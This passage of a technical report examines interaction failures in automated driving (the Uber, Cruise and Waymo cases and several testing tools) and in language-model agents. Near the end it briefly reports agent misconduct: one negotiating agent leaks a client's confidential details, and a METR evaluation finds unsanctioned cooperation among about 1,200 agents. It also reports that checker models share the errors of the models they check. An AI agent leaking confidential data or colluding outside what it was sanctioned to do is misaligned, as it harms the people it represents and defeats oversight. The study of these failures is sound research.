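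The crash was an interaction failure in the loose sense. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures, and the tracking and braking rules worked as designed. But the classifier never recognised a pedestrian, and the operator broke Uber's rules. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's own system was driving.

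### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. A regulatory filing by Cruise (2024) includes Exponent's analysis, with parts blacked out. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her:

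| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the robotaxi is about 6.55 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
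| 5.8 | It enters a fault state and begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 6 metres further on |

Exponent considers the first impact hard to avoid. To prevent it, the robotaxi would have had to request braking by the time the woman landed in its lane, and an attentive human driver would probably have hit her too. But a human driver would have realised the car had struck something and would have checked before driving on.

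The robotaxi drove on because its software got the location of the impact wrong. The software works out where a collision occurred from tracking data recorded just before it. At that moment, the lidars that supply this data could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car, and the software registered a side impact. As a result, the robotaxi tried to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash.

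The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but the map labelled the edge of that lane wrongly, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The system for detecting collisions had triggered the movement that dragged the pedestrian, at up to 12 km/h. The car stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

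This case fits the loose definition closely. The robotaxi would have made an emergency stop if it had identified the impact location correctly, and it would already have been in an acceptable place if it had identified the lane edge correctly. It moved forward because it got both wrong. Changing labels, which mattered so much in Tempe, did not contribute here, because after a collision the software treats every object that isn't a vehicle as a person.

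Exponent had to rely on information from Cruise and could not guarantee that it was complete. Independent scrutiny is also limited, because Koopman (2024), an academic analysis of the crash, draws on the same Cruise-commissioned investigation.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut, 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. A car may also send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it has chosen the safest option. These employees answer questions from the driving software, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

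Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the slow responses added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, had the cars park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One city supervisor described fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars. Dividing the 1,600 stoppages by the 7,000 crossings wouldn't give a failure rate, because one car could stop several times and some stops may not have been at dark signals. Waymo's account also gives no times, so outsiders can't reconstruct the backlog minute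 by minute.

A backlog can build up quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 3, but receive 14 during a power cut. The backlog grows by 4 requests a minute, so after 15 minutes 60 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask has to wait 6 minutes. If some of the waiting cars block others, the blocked cars may send requests too.

Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that images from that day show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. He also suspects that poor handling of the queue could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have, but he labels this as speculation. It is unclear whether the loss of cellular networks cut off any cars, and Waymo mentions only the backlog.

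At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews, according to San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA. Firefighters who needed a car moved could therefore face a longer wait just when more cars were in their way.

Of the three cases, this one comes closest to the strict definition. For a single car, pausing briefly at a dark signal to request confirmation is a precaution, and Waymo says the same procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. The company had introduced it early in its deployment and began adapting it to the size of the fleet only after this outage. Philip Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise crash appears above, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

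Whether the failure was strict depends on what counts as a component. The cars may have met their specifications. The remote service was too slow, but that broke a specification only if Waymo had set a maximum response time for a city-wide power cut. Waymo has not said whether it had.

### Is "emergent" another name for a bad specification?

Engineers often call strict interaction failures "emergent", meaning that they arise from the whole and not from any part. A sceptic can reply that the word only obscures a badly specified component. On this view, Uber's designers should not have told the software to ignore an object's history when its label changed, and Waymo should have specified a remote service that could cope with a power cut. ISO 21448 already calls such gaps "insufficiency of specification", so the sceptic sees no need for another term.

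The Cruise crash gives the sceptic a good argument that the component was bad all along because its specification was flawed. Exponent found no evidence of a software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Yet in November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because of a defect in how the cars behave after a collision, according to NHTSA. The two findings are compatible if a fault is a departure from the design and a defect is a flaw in the design itself.

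In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is not a property of a component, because the same behaviour can be safe in one system and deadly in another. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most probable explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which was normal for them, and the software, which was written to treat that signal as touchdown, shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Both the legs and the software met their specifications, so an engineer who studied only one of them would have had no reason to object.

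Leveson therefore starts with constraints on the whole system, such as "the engines must not shut down before landing". Each constraint needs a controller to enforce it, which may be software, an operator, a manager or a regulator. In her account, accidents happen when that control is missing or inadequate, often because the controller's model of the situation is wrong. Analysts can use STPA, a procedure based on this approach, to look for such gaps before an accident.

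For the Tempe crash, one constraint would be that something must always be ready to brake hard for a person in the road. Uber's software delayed braking to give the operator time to act. Volvo's emergency braking was off because Uber's software was driving. The operator stopped watching the road, which the NTSB calls a typical effect of automation complacency. Each safeguard was inactive partly because another was supposed to be there, a circular dependence that doesn't appear in any one component's specification.

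The sceptic can always name a specification that would have prevented an accident after it has happened, but a tester who checks beforehand whether the tracker follows its rule on changing labels will find that it does, and will pass it. To see that the rule is dangerous, the tester needs to know how often labels change, what the software predicts without an object's history, and how late the car may brake. Leveson is right about this, and it is the part of the dispute that affects testing. Testing a single component only checks it against its specification, so someone has to look for bad specifications in the combined system.

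The sceptic is right that "emergent" explains nothing by itself. Calling a failure emergent can also excuse it, by implying that nobody could have foreseen it. But Uber's test drivers regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Smith calls the conditions during the power cut unusual but foreseeable. Leveson's approach also has a weakness, since almost any accident can be redescribed afterwards as a constraint that nobody enforced. An accident therefore can't prove the approach wrong, and the fairer test is whether analysts who use it find hazards that others miss.

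Good constraints are hard to write, even with the right approach. A rule that a car must stay where it is after any contact with a person, until somebody has checked, would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. But Waymo's cars were following something close to a more general rule, to stop and wait for a human whenever the software is unsure, when they blocked the streets two years later.

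## How do testers look for failures between components?

Component tests need little computation, because engineers can run a detector on thousands of images without simulating a drive. In *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021) consider this the major advantage of component tests, but note that these tests miss the interactions between components. Tests of the whole system include these interactions, but the tester then has to work out what caused each crash.

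Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, measured how loosely component errors and crashes are connected. They used Pylot, an open-source driving system made of modules, in the CARLA simulator. They took 100 runs that had gone well and repeated them with random noise in the output of one module. In perception, they resized or shifted the boxes around detected objects. In prediction and planning, they moved the points of the paths. The table gives the share of runs that then failed, averaged over three repetitions:

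| Module and size of the noise | Mild | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (10%, 20% or 50% of the box) | 3% | 4% | 19% |
| Prediction (0.1, 0.5 or 1 metre) | 1% | 17% | 45% |
| Planning (0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 metres) | 3% | 15% | 31% |

(For moderate noise in perception, the paper reports 6%, but its three repetitions average 4%.) A component test that flags every box with a 20% error would therefore report many errors that the rest of the system tolerates. Real errors may do more damage than this noise, because random errors can partly cancel out from one frame to the next, while a detector that misjudges a lorry's position tends to repeat the error while the scene looks the same.

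Wang and colleagues also ran two existing search tools on Pylot for six hours each and checked which modules had made errors just before each crash. They could not attribute 47 of the 98 failures found by AVFuzzer, or 190 of the 265 found by BehAVExplor, to a single module. In these cases, several modules had typically made errors.

### Finding crashes that one module causes

To assign a crash to a module, the tester needs an oracle for each module that doesn't blame it for errors it received from earlier modules. Wang and colleagues built four:

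- Perception: how well do the detected boxes overlap the true ones? Nearby objects count more.
- Prediction: how far is the predicted path from the path the object really took? If perception placed a car 30 centimetres too far left, the oracle first shifts the car's true path 30 centimetres left.
- Planning: does the planned path cross the predicted path of any detected object? A pedestrian whom perception missed doesn't count against the planner.
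- Control: how far are the car's position and speed from the plan one step later?

A crash counts as caused by a module if only that module exceeded its error threshold in the last half-second. MoDitector searches for such crashes by maximising this score:

score = Σ (error of the target module − average error of the others) − smallest distance to another object

The sum covers the last half-second of the run. If a scene scores well, the program makes small changes to the weather and the other vehicles' speeds. If it scores badly, the program usually gives the vehicles new routes and draws new weather.

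In four traffic situations, such as merging onto a highway and turning left without traffic lights, MoDitector found an average of 216.7 crashes caused by the targeted module. BehAVExplor, the best of the three other tools, found 79.0. BehAVExplor's figures for the separate situations add up to about 85, which hardly changes the comparison. MoDitector found the most crashes for prediction, 75.3, and the fewest for control, 14.3. Each run lasted three hours, but MoDitector needs a separate run for each target module. If the untargeted tools had only one run to cover all four modules, part of MoDitector's lead comes from its extra running time.

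To give engineers a clear repair target, Wang and colleagues exclude crashes that involve several modules. Their method subtracts the other modules' errors, which steers the search away from such crashes, and the oracle discards any that turn up. They leave failures with several causes to future work, but a tester looking for interactions needs to find those failures.

The same four oracles could be used for the opposite search, rewarding crashes in which every module stays below its threshold. These would be interaction failures in the strict sense if the thresholds matched the modules' specifications, but at present the match is poor. The prediction module counts as in error if it is off by about 10 centimetres for a nearby object, yet noise of that size made only 1% of runs fail. The perception score, as printed, gets worse with distance even when every bounding box is perfect, and exceeds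 the threshold once the detected objects are on average more than half the sensing range away. If Wang and colleagues used the same thresholds to sort BehAVExplor's crashes, some of the 190 probably had one real cause and a harmless error in another module.

### When several functions share the brakes

In many cars, several assistance functions can operate the same brakes. Cruise control may command acceleration because the car ahead is pulling away, while pedestrian protection commands hard braking because someone is stepping off the kerb. An integration component selects which command reaches the brakes. Even if each function is correct, the car can hit the pedestrian if the integration rules select the wrong command.

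In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) developed FITEST, a search method for finding such failures. They tested two versions of SafeDrive, a system by the company IEE. Both combine cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking, but with different integration rules. Each test scene contains the car, a car ahead, a crossing pedestrian and one traffic sign. The search varies their positions and speeds and picks one of ten fog levels.

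There are five safety requirements, such as "no collision with pedestrians", and one function is responsible for each. For every combination of a requirement and a branch of the integration rules, FITEST looks for a scene that brings this score down to zero:

| Score | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Above 2, up to 3 | The car has not reached this branch of the rules |
| Above 1, up to 2 | The branch has run, but has not replaced the responsible function's command with a less safe one |
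| Above 0, up to 1 | The branch has replaced the command with a less safe one, but the car has met the requirement |
| 0 | The branch has replaced the command with a less safe one, and the car has violated the requirement |

Suppose pedestrian protection orders 80% braking and the integration component passes on only 40%. The score is then x/(x + 1), where x is the distance to the pedestrian in metres. A near miss at 3 metres scores 0.75 and one at 1 metre scores 0.5, so the search continues from the second scene because its score is lower.

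FITEST is a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters its best scenes to make new ones. It is "many-objective" because it pursues all these combinations at once. Simulating a scene can take a few minutes, so the program keeps only the scene closest to each goal it hasn't reached. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared their score with two simpler ones, running each 20 times for 12 hours per system. The table gives the average number of interaction failures found:

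| Goal of the search | SafeDrive1 | SafeDrive2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replacement and violation in each branch | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Violation in each branch | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Run each branch | 0.4 | 1.8 |

All three searches ran every branch of the integration rules, so an engineer who measured only branch coverage would have seen 100% each time and had no reason to keep testing.

To confirm a failure, the program reran the scene with only the responsible function switched on. If the car then met the requirement, the failure counted as an interaction. This check is reasonable but not conclusive. Switching off cruise control changes the whole drive, so the car may avoid hitting the pedestrian only because it arrives more slowly. A stricter check would leave all four functions on and change only the disputed brake command.

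The score can also miss failures because it reaches zero only if the unsafe command and the violation occur in the same time step. If the integration component suppresses the brakes for a second and then applies them fully, but too late, the command is safe again by the time of the crash, so the score stays above zero.

The failures appear to be real. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues showed IEE's engineers four of them, picked at random. The engineers had not known about any of them, agreed that no single function was at fault, and saw ways to change the rules. *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) later described a program that automates the rule changes too. It repaired the rules of two industrial systems in under 16 hours.

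The 2018 method needs the integration component's code but not the functions' code. It works on models that engineers build before they write the final software, so it can catch a bad rule early. It can't catch failures that the final software's architecture introduces, such as a late message.

### Choosing which faults to inject

Testers can also study how components depend on each other by breaking one and checking whether the others compensate. Injecting faults at random wastes most runs. Suppose a tester has an hour of simulated driving at ten frames a second and can force any of 20 internal values to its minimum or maximum. That makes 1.44 million possible faults, and simulating one minute for each would take 1,000 days. Nearly all would be harmless. For example, a brief burst of throttle does little on an empty road but can cause a crash if another car is just cutting in.

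DriveFI, a tool from 2019, uses a causal model to choose which faults to simulate. The model learns from recorded drives how each module's values depend on the other modules and on the previous moment. DriveFI uses it to estimate how a forced value would change the safety margin, which is the free distance ahead minus the distance the car needs to stop. It then simulates only the faults that it predicts will make the margin negative. The estimate takes far less time than a simulation, but DriveFI never simulates a dangerous fault if the model wrongly classifies it as harmless. A careful tester would also simulate a random sample of the rejected faults.

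FusED (2022) searches for scenes in which a driver-assistance system combines camera and radar data badly, even when no component is broken. The most useful scenes are those where one sensor locates the car ahead about correctly but the combined estimate is wrong. When a scene ends in a crash, the tool reruns it with a different way of combining the data to check whether the original method caused the crash.

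Newer tools such as FaultGene inject a wider range of faults. DriveFI's idea is still useful for them because each kind of fault a tester adds increases the number of possible faults.

### Deriving a test from a hazard analysis

Search and fault injection explore only what somebody has made adjustable. STPA, a hazard analysis based on Leveson's work, helps testers decide what to make adjustable. In an invented example, a car has a camera monitor that marks the view as "degraded" within 0.2 seconds of glare starting and clears the mark within 0.2 seconds of it ending. The car's planner slows it from 80 to 60 km/h once the mark has been set for two continuous seconds. The designers added this delay so that a single flash of sunlight doesn't make the car brake.

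The analysis starts with the harm to avoid, here hitting a pedestrian, and the state of the system that could lead to it. In glare, the detector finds pedestrians only within 30 metres. On dry asphalt, with half a second to react, the car needs about 45 metres to stop from 80 km/h and 27.5 metres from 60 km/h. So the constraint is that the car must drive slowly enough to stop within the detector's current range.

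Next, the analyst draws who controls what. The planner controls the speed, and it depends on the monitor to know how good the view is. The analyst then goes through four ways in which the command "slow down" can be unsafe:

| Command "slow down" | Unsafe when |
|---|---|
| Missing | The view is degraded and the car is doing 80 km/h |
| Given | The view is clear and another car is close behind |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car reaches a pedestrian before it has slowed |
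| Ended too soon or continued too long | The car speeds up while glare still hides the road |

For each row, the analyst asks how it could happen even though both components work as specified. For the first row, an easily missed answer is that a low sun shining between buildings may expose the car to a repeating pattern of 1.5 seconds of glare and half a second of shade. The monitor correctly sets and clears its mark, but the mark never lasts two seconds, so the planner correctly does nothing and the car continues at 80 km/h.

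The tester therefore simulates a street with 33 metres of glare followed by 11 metres of shade, repeated several times, and places a pedestrian in a later stretch of glare. The car passes if it has slowed to 60 km/h by the time it reaches that stretch. A car with the design above would fail and hit the pedestrian at about 53 km/h.

Testing the monitor or the planner alone would not expose the problem. Even a test of both together would miss it if the tester used ten seconds of steady glare, which is the obvious way to test a glare monitor. A pairwise coverage table would also miss it unless it listed the rhythm of the glare as a factor. Once the analysis has identified the rhythm, testers can run a search that varies the lengths of glare and shade to measure how common the failure is across streets.

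STPA doesn't involve running the system or estimating how likely a failure is. It depends on the analyst asking why a correct component might still do harm. An analyst who draws the monitor as a "good or bad" signal, with no timing, would miss this case.

### Several automated cars at once

Most driving simulations contain one automated car among vehicles that follow fixed scripts. On a real street, the other car may run similar software and react to the first. The two can then get in each other's way, like people in a corridor who both step aside in the same direction. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an automated car avoids a scripted vehicle, but the two collide when both are automated, with the same starting points and destinations as before.

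The tool EVITA searches for scenes with many reactions between cars. It counts a reaction when a car noticeably changes its planned path and something nearby, such as another car or a traffic light, probably explains the change. It sorts reactions by how the path changed, for instance to the left or further ahead. It favors scenes with many kinds of reactions and as few cars as possible, because a crash between two cars is easier to understand than one among eight.

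Cavaleri and colleagues tested FrenetiX, a motion planner, on five highway and suburban maps with two to eight cars, and Baidu's Apollo, a complete driving system, on a city map with two to five cars. They compared EVITA with DoppelTest, an earlier tool that also uses several automated cars but searches directly for collisions and traffic violations. Two collisions count as different kinds if they differ in the part of the car hit, the relative speed or the angle.

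With FrenetiX, EVITA found more kinds of collision on every map. With Apollo, it found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, while DoppelTest found 30 of 4 kinds. Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied reactions lead to more varied collisions. The Apollo result doesn't fit this explanation, because EVITA found more kinds of collision there despite producing slightly less varied reactions than DoppelTest. Something else in EVITA's search must have helped, perhaps its preference for scenes with few cars.

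The experiment also doesn't show how many of these collisions needed two automated cars, because both tools it compared use several. To find out, the tester could replace one of the two cars in each collision with a scripted vehicle on the same route, as in the opening example. If the remaining car still crashes, an ordinary test with one automated car would probably have found the problem.

All the cars in a scene ran the same software, so the results don't cover encounters between cars from different makers. The scenes were also short and small. A FrenetiX run lasts at most 20 seconds, and the results count collisions and broken traffic rules, so they would miss a jam like Waymo's in San Francisco, where cars waited for minutes without hitting anything. To find such a jam, a tester would have to simulate a large fleet and the remote staff who answer its requests, and count waiting time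 as a failure.

### Replacing one component with the truth

After a crash in simulation, the tester can rerun the scene with one component's output replaced by the correct answer. The simulator tracks every object's position, so it can supply a perfect object list. If the crash doesn't happen again, the component's error was necessary for it, but may not have been the only cause.

The cup-handling robot from earlier shows the difference. Its gripper misses the cup if it arrives more than 12 millimetres off. Suppose the camera and arm errors point in the same direction:

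| Camera error | Arm error | Total | With a perfect camera | With a perfect arm | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 mm | 2 mm | 16 mm, fails | 2 mm, works | 14 mm, fails | Camera alone |
| 9 mm | 4 mm | 13 mm, fails | 4 mm, works | 9 mm, works | Both together |
| 14 mm | 13 mm | 27 mm, fails | 13 mm, fails | 14 mm, fails | Either one is enough |

A tester who replaces only the camera's output gets the same result in the first two rows and would blame the camera both times. In the third row, the tester would wrongly rule out the camera, even though it is bad enough to cause the failure by itself. The tester has to replace each component separately, and then several together. Four components give 16 combinations, including the original run, so testing them all is practical for a few important crashes but not for hundreds.

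Wang and colleagues used replacement to check MoDitector's diagnoses, but replaced only the module that their oracle had identified as the cause. The crash disappeared in 89.2% of perception cases, 89.3% of prediction cases, and all planning and control cases. The planning and control results are weak evidence that the diagnoses were right. No single correct plan exists, so the replacement output for those modules was immediate braking, which could prevent a crash whatever had caused it. Replacing a module that the oracle had ruled out would have been a useful comparison, since the crash should then still happen.

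The high rates are also surprising because the replacement began at the module's first error within the last half-second before the crash. In half a second, a car braking hard on dry asphalt travels only about 90 centimetres less than it would without braking. Either most of the crashes were slow or glancing, or the replacement began earlier than the paper describes.

Replacement is also more complicated in a closed loop. As with any failure, the tester should first rerun the crash unchanged. A perfect prediction is also hard to define. Wang and colleagues took it from the recording of the original run, which works as long as the other vehicles follow fixed routes. In an EVITA scene, the other cars react, so the recorded future becomes wrong once the first car brakes.

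Testers can avoid the reruns by analysing the crash recording. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *ACAV*, built a tool that cuts a recording down to the relevant seconds and lists probable causes by checking the modules' messages against safety rules. They tested it on 1,206 crashes of Apollo versions to which they had added known faults. The tool correctly identified the cause in 96.44% of the crashes triggered by prediction faults and 85.73% of those triggered by planning faults, which is good evidence that it can trace crashes to known faults.

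Crashes without a planted fault can have several causes. In one example from Sun and colleagues, Apollo overtakes a vehicle at an intersection because it has mispredicted the path of a second one. By the time it corrects the prediction, the car is travelling at 39 km/h and is less than 14 metres from the second vehicle. It decides to yield, but skids and hits that vehicle. Sun and colleagues list the prediction, the decision to overtake and the skid as causes. Across 110 such recordings, the tool explained 103 and found 264 causal events, an average of about 2.6 per explained crash. Of those events, 103 were labelled "vehicle out of control". If that means once in every explained crash, the label doesn't help an engineer tell one crash from another.

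All these methods need outputs that pass from one component to the next. An end-to-end network has no object list to correct, and nobody knows what the right values of its internal activations would be. The tester can still replace its inputs, for example by swapping images of a foggy scene for images of the same scene without fog. If the crash no longer happens, the fog was necessary for it.

Testers can also compare two versions of the same network. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) search for scenes in which an update changes how well an end-to-end driving system handles a small alteration, such as an added pedestrian. A second program summarises these scenes as rules. To give an invented example, a rule might be that the new version does worse if the fog is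 dense and a pedestrian starts close to the road. Such a rule describes a pattern in the scenes the search found, so the tester has to check it by changing one condition at a time. If the failure disappears when only the fog is removed, and also when only the pedestrian is removed, both conditions mattered.

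## What do interaction failures look like in agents built from language models?

An agent built from a language model passes many readable messages between its components, unlike an end-to-end driving network, which passes none. The agent carries out tasks on a computer, such as booking a trip or repairing a program. The language model picks each action using a screenshot, a web page's text or a camera image, along with notes from a memory that summarizes earlier steps. Tools carry out the action. A checker, often a second language model, decides whether the result is good enough, and other agents may take over parts of the task.

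Suppose a user asks an agent for a refundable hotel room under 150 euros. After forty steps, the agent's memory component shortens its notes to fit its length limit and drops the word "refundable", which hasn't come up since the start. The model books the cheapest room, the booking tool works, and the checker confirms that a booking exists at the right price. Each component worked as designed, but the user can't cancel for a refund. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes how agents lose safety rules in the same way. Tuning a memory to keep what the task needs doesn't favor keeping a rule that matters only when the agent is about to break it.

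The hotel booking could be an interaction failure in the strict sense, but real cases are harder to classify because a language model rarely has a specification precise enough to show whether an answer violates it.

### A hundred steps at 99% reliability

If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all t steps succeed is:

P(success) = pᵗ

If each step is 99% reliable, an agent completes 100 steps without a failure about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% if each step is 99.9% reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that a small gain in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish. By this formula, the chance of success falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99% and about 693 steps at 99.9%.

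The formula treats every error as final, but agents can recover. If a program won't run, the agent can read the error message and fix the code. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time.

Agents can also build on their errors. One that misreads a date may go on to book the flight, the hotel and the car for the wrong week. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured an average step accuracy of 0.58 in the first third of long runs and 0.44 in the last third, and found that agents rarely recovered after an error. These findings are probably connected, because an agent that goes wrong early and doesn't recover takes many wrong steps in the last third.

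When errors cause further errors, they cluster in a few runs. Suppose one step in 100 is wrong on average. If the errors are independent, about 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one. If they come in bursts of ten, only about 10% of runs contain an error, but those runs are ruined. *The Horizon Gap* describes a similar pattern, in which runs tend to end either well or very badly, and nobody can yet reliably predict which.

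*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that success falls faster than the formula predicts. One of its ten models, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 33.0% (0.758⁴), but the model completed only 22.2%. The paper suggests that agents persist in their errors. That alone can't explain the gap, because clustered errors leave more runs intact, as the burst example shows. Either serious errors become more likely as a run goes on, or the longer tasks contain harder steps.

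Qwen3 30B is also not typical. Average success across the ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones. That is better than the figure of about 34% that the formula, which assumes independent steps, predicts from the short-task average.

Dividing the work differently can also help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) achieved the result in its title by splitting the task into the smallest possible steps. Even at a rate of one uncorrected error per 100,000 steps, the chance of a perfect run would have been about 1 in 22,000. But somebody has to define the steps beforehand, which is hard for a task like "plan my trip".

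### Sorting the failures of agent teams

The most widely used list of failures in teams of agents comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected 1,642 traces, which are logs of complete runs, from seven systems, and distinguished 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task description (11.8%) |
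| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Wrong check (9.1%), missing or incomplete check (8.2%) |

Many of the systems had a checker, but it often checked too little. One checker passed a chess program because its code compiled, without testing whether the program followed the rules of chess.

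The second category overstates how often agents fail because of each other, since its most common failure, acting against one's own reasoning, can occur when an agent works alone. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapted much of the list to single agents, treating communication breakdowns as information lost between steps.

Human annotators agreed well on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but that figure comes from only 15 traces. A language model that labelled traces reached 0.77 against the experts. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators used four categories derived from the same list and reached only 0.62 when each had to name the main category. The gap between 44.2% and 23.5% is probably real, but kinds of failure whose shares differ by a percentage point can't be reliably ranked. The shares also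 depend on which seven systems were studied. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that a designer can't tell from the list which failures a new system will have.

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, extracted 1,196 failures from developers' public reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They mapped 63% of these to types missing from the 2025 list. The most common type was a failing external tool or service, which made up 26.3% of the GitHub failures but 2.8% of those they found in research papers. They attributed 0.8% of the GitHub failures to the agent and its surroundings together. They had split each report into single faults before labelling it, so this low figure doesn't show that interaction failures are rare.

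In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) focus on how agents correct errors rather than how they make them. They studied debates in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Of 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer, 94.9% contained a failure to recover. A high figure is expected, since a debate that ends wrong has by definition not corrected its mistake. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Of these, 91.2% also contained an error, and faulty reasoning was equally common in both groups, at 35%.

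The debates also tended to preserve the initial majority's view. When that majority was wrong, the group corrected itself only about a third of the time. A correct minority won over the group in 5.8% of debates and lost in 13.5%. The agents ran on open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, so stronger models may correct themselves more often.

Agents that represent different people can fail in further ways. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs, including negotiations between a buyer's agent and a seller's, with recent models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. They found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against the source. They relied partly on automatic labelling, so they may have missed a few cases, but such checks are clearly rare.

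Even agents that noticed a contradiction often failed to act on it. A merchant told one shopping agent to wait 18 days for new stock. The agent saw units available in the warehouse list but still gave up on the purchase.

A test that checks only the outcome can miss such failures. In one negotiation over a service outage, both agents filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential details about the cause of the outage, and it scored 4 out of 10 for conduct.

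Larger groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent would not show. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe unsanctioned cooperation in an evaluation with about 1,200 agents.

### Why a second model catches less than expected

Developers often use a different model as the checker, or let several models vote, in the hope that different models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They looked at questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

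| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies, so choosing two strong models from different companies doesn't solve the problem of shared errors.

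Some of this agreement may have simple causes. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, which is still a problem because a checker is likely to accept it too. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models appear to share errors, because they would all be marked wrong for the same correct answer.

Suppose a model gets 10% of four-option questions wrong. An equally accurate checker answers each question separately and approves the model's answer if the two match. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and give the same wrong answer on a third of those, so 0.33% of all answers are wrong but approved. Now suppose the checker also fails on half the questions the model gets wrong (an invented figure) and, when both are wrong, picks the same wrong option 60% of the time, as on Helm. The share of wrong but approved answers is now 10% × 0.5 × 0.6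 = 3%, nine times as high. The checker catches 70% of the model's errors, but a developer who assumed independence would expect 97%.

Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The paper attributes this to shared errors, although weaker models in the vote could also have lowered the score. It also concludes that the group "knows" the answer because at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. This is weak evidence, because if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a correct answer 98.7% of the time.

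Shared errors also distort tests that use a language model to decide whether answers are correct. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrated stronger models, sometimes marking their correct answers wrong.

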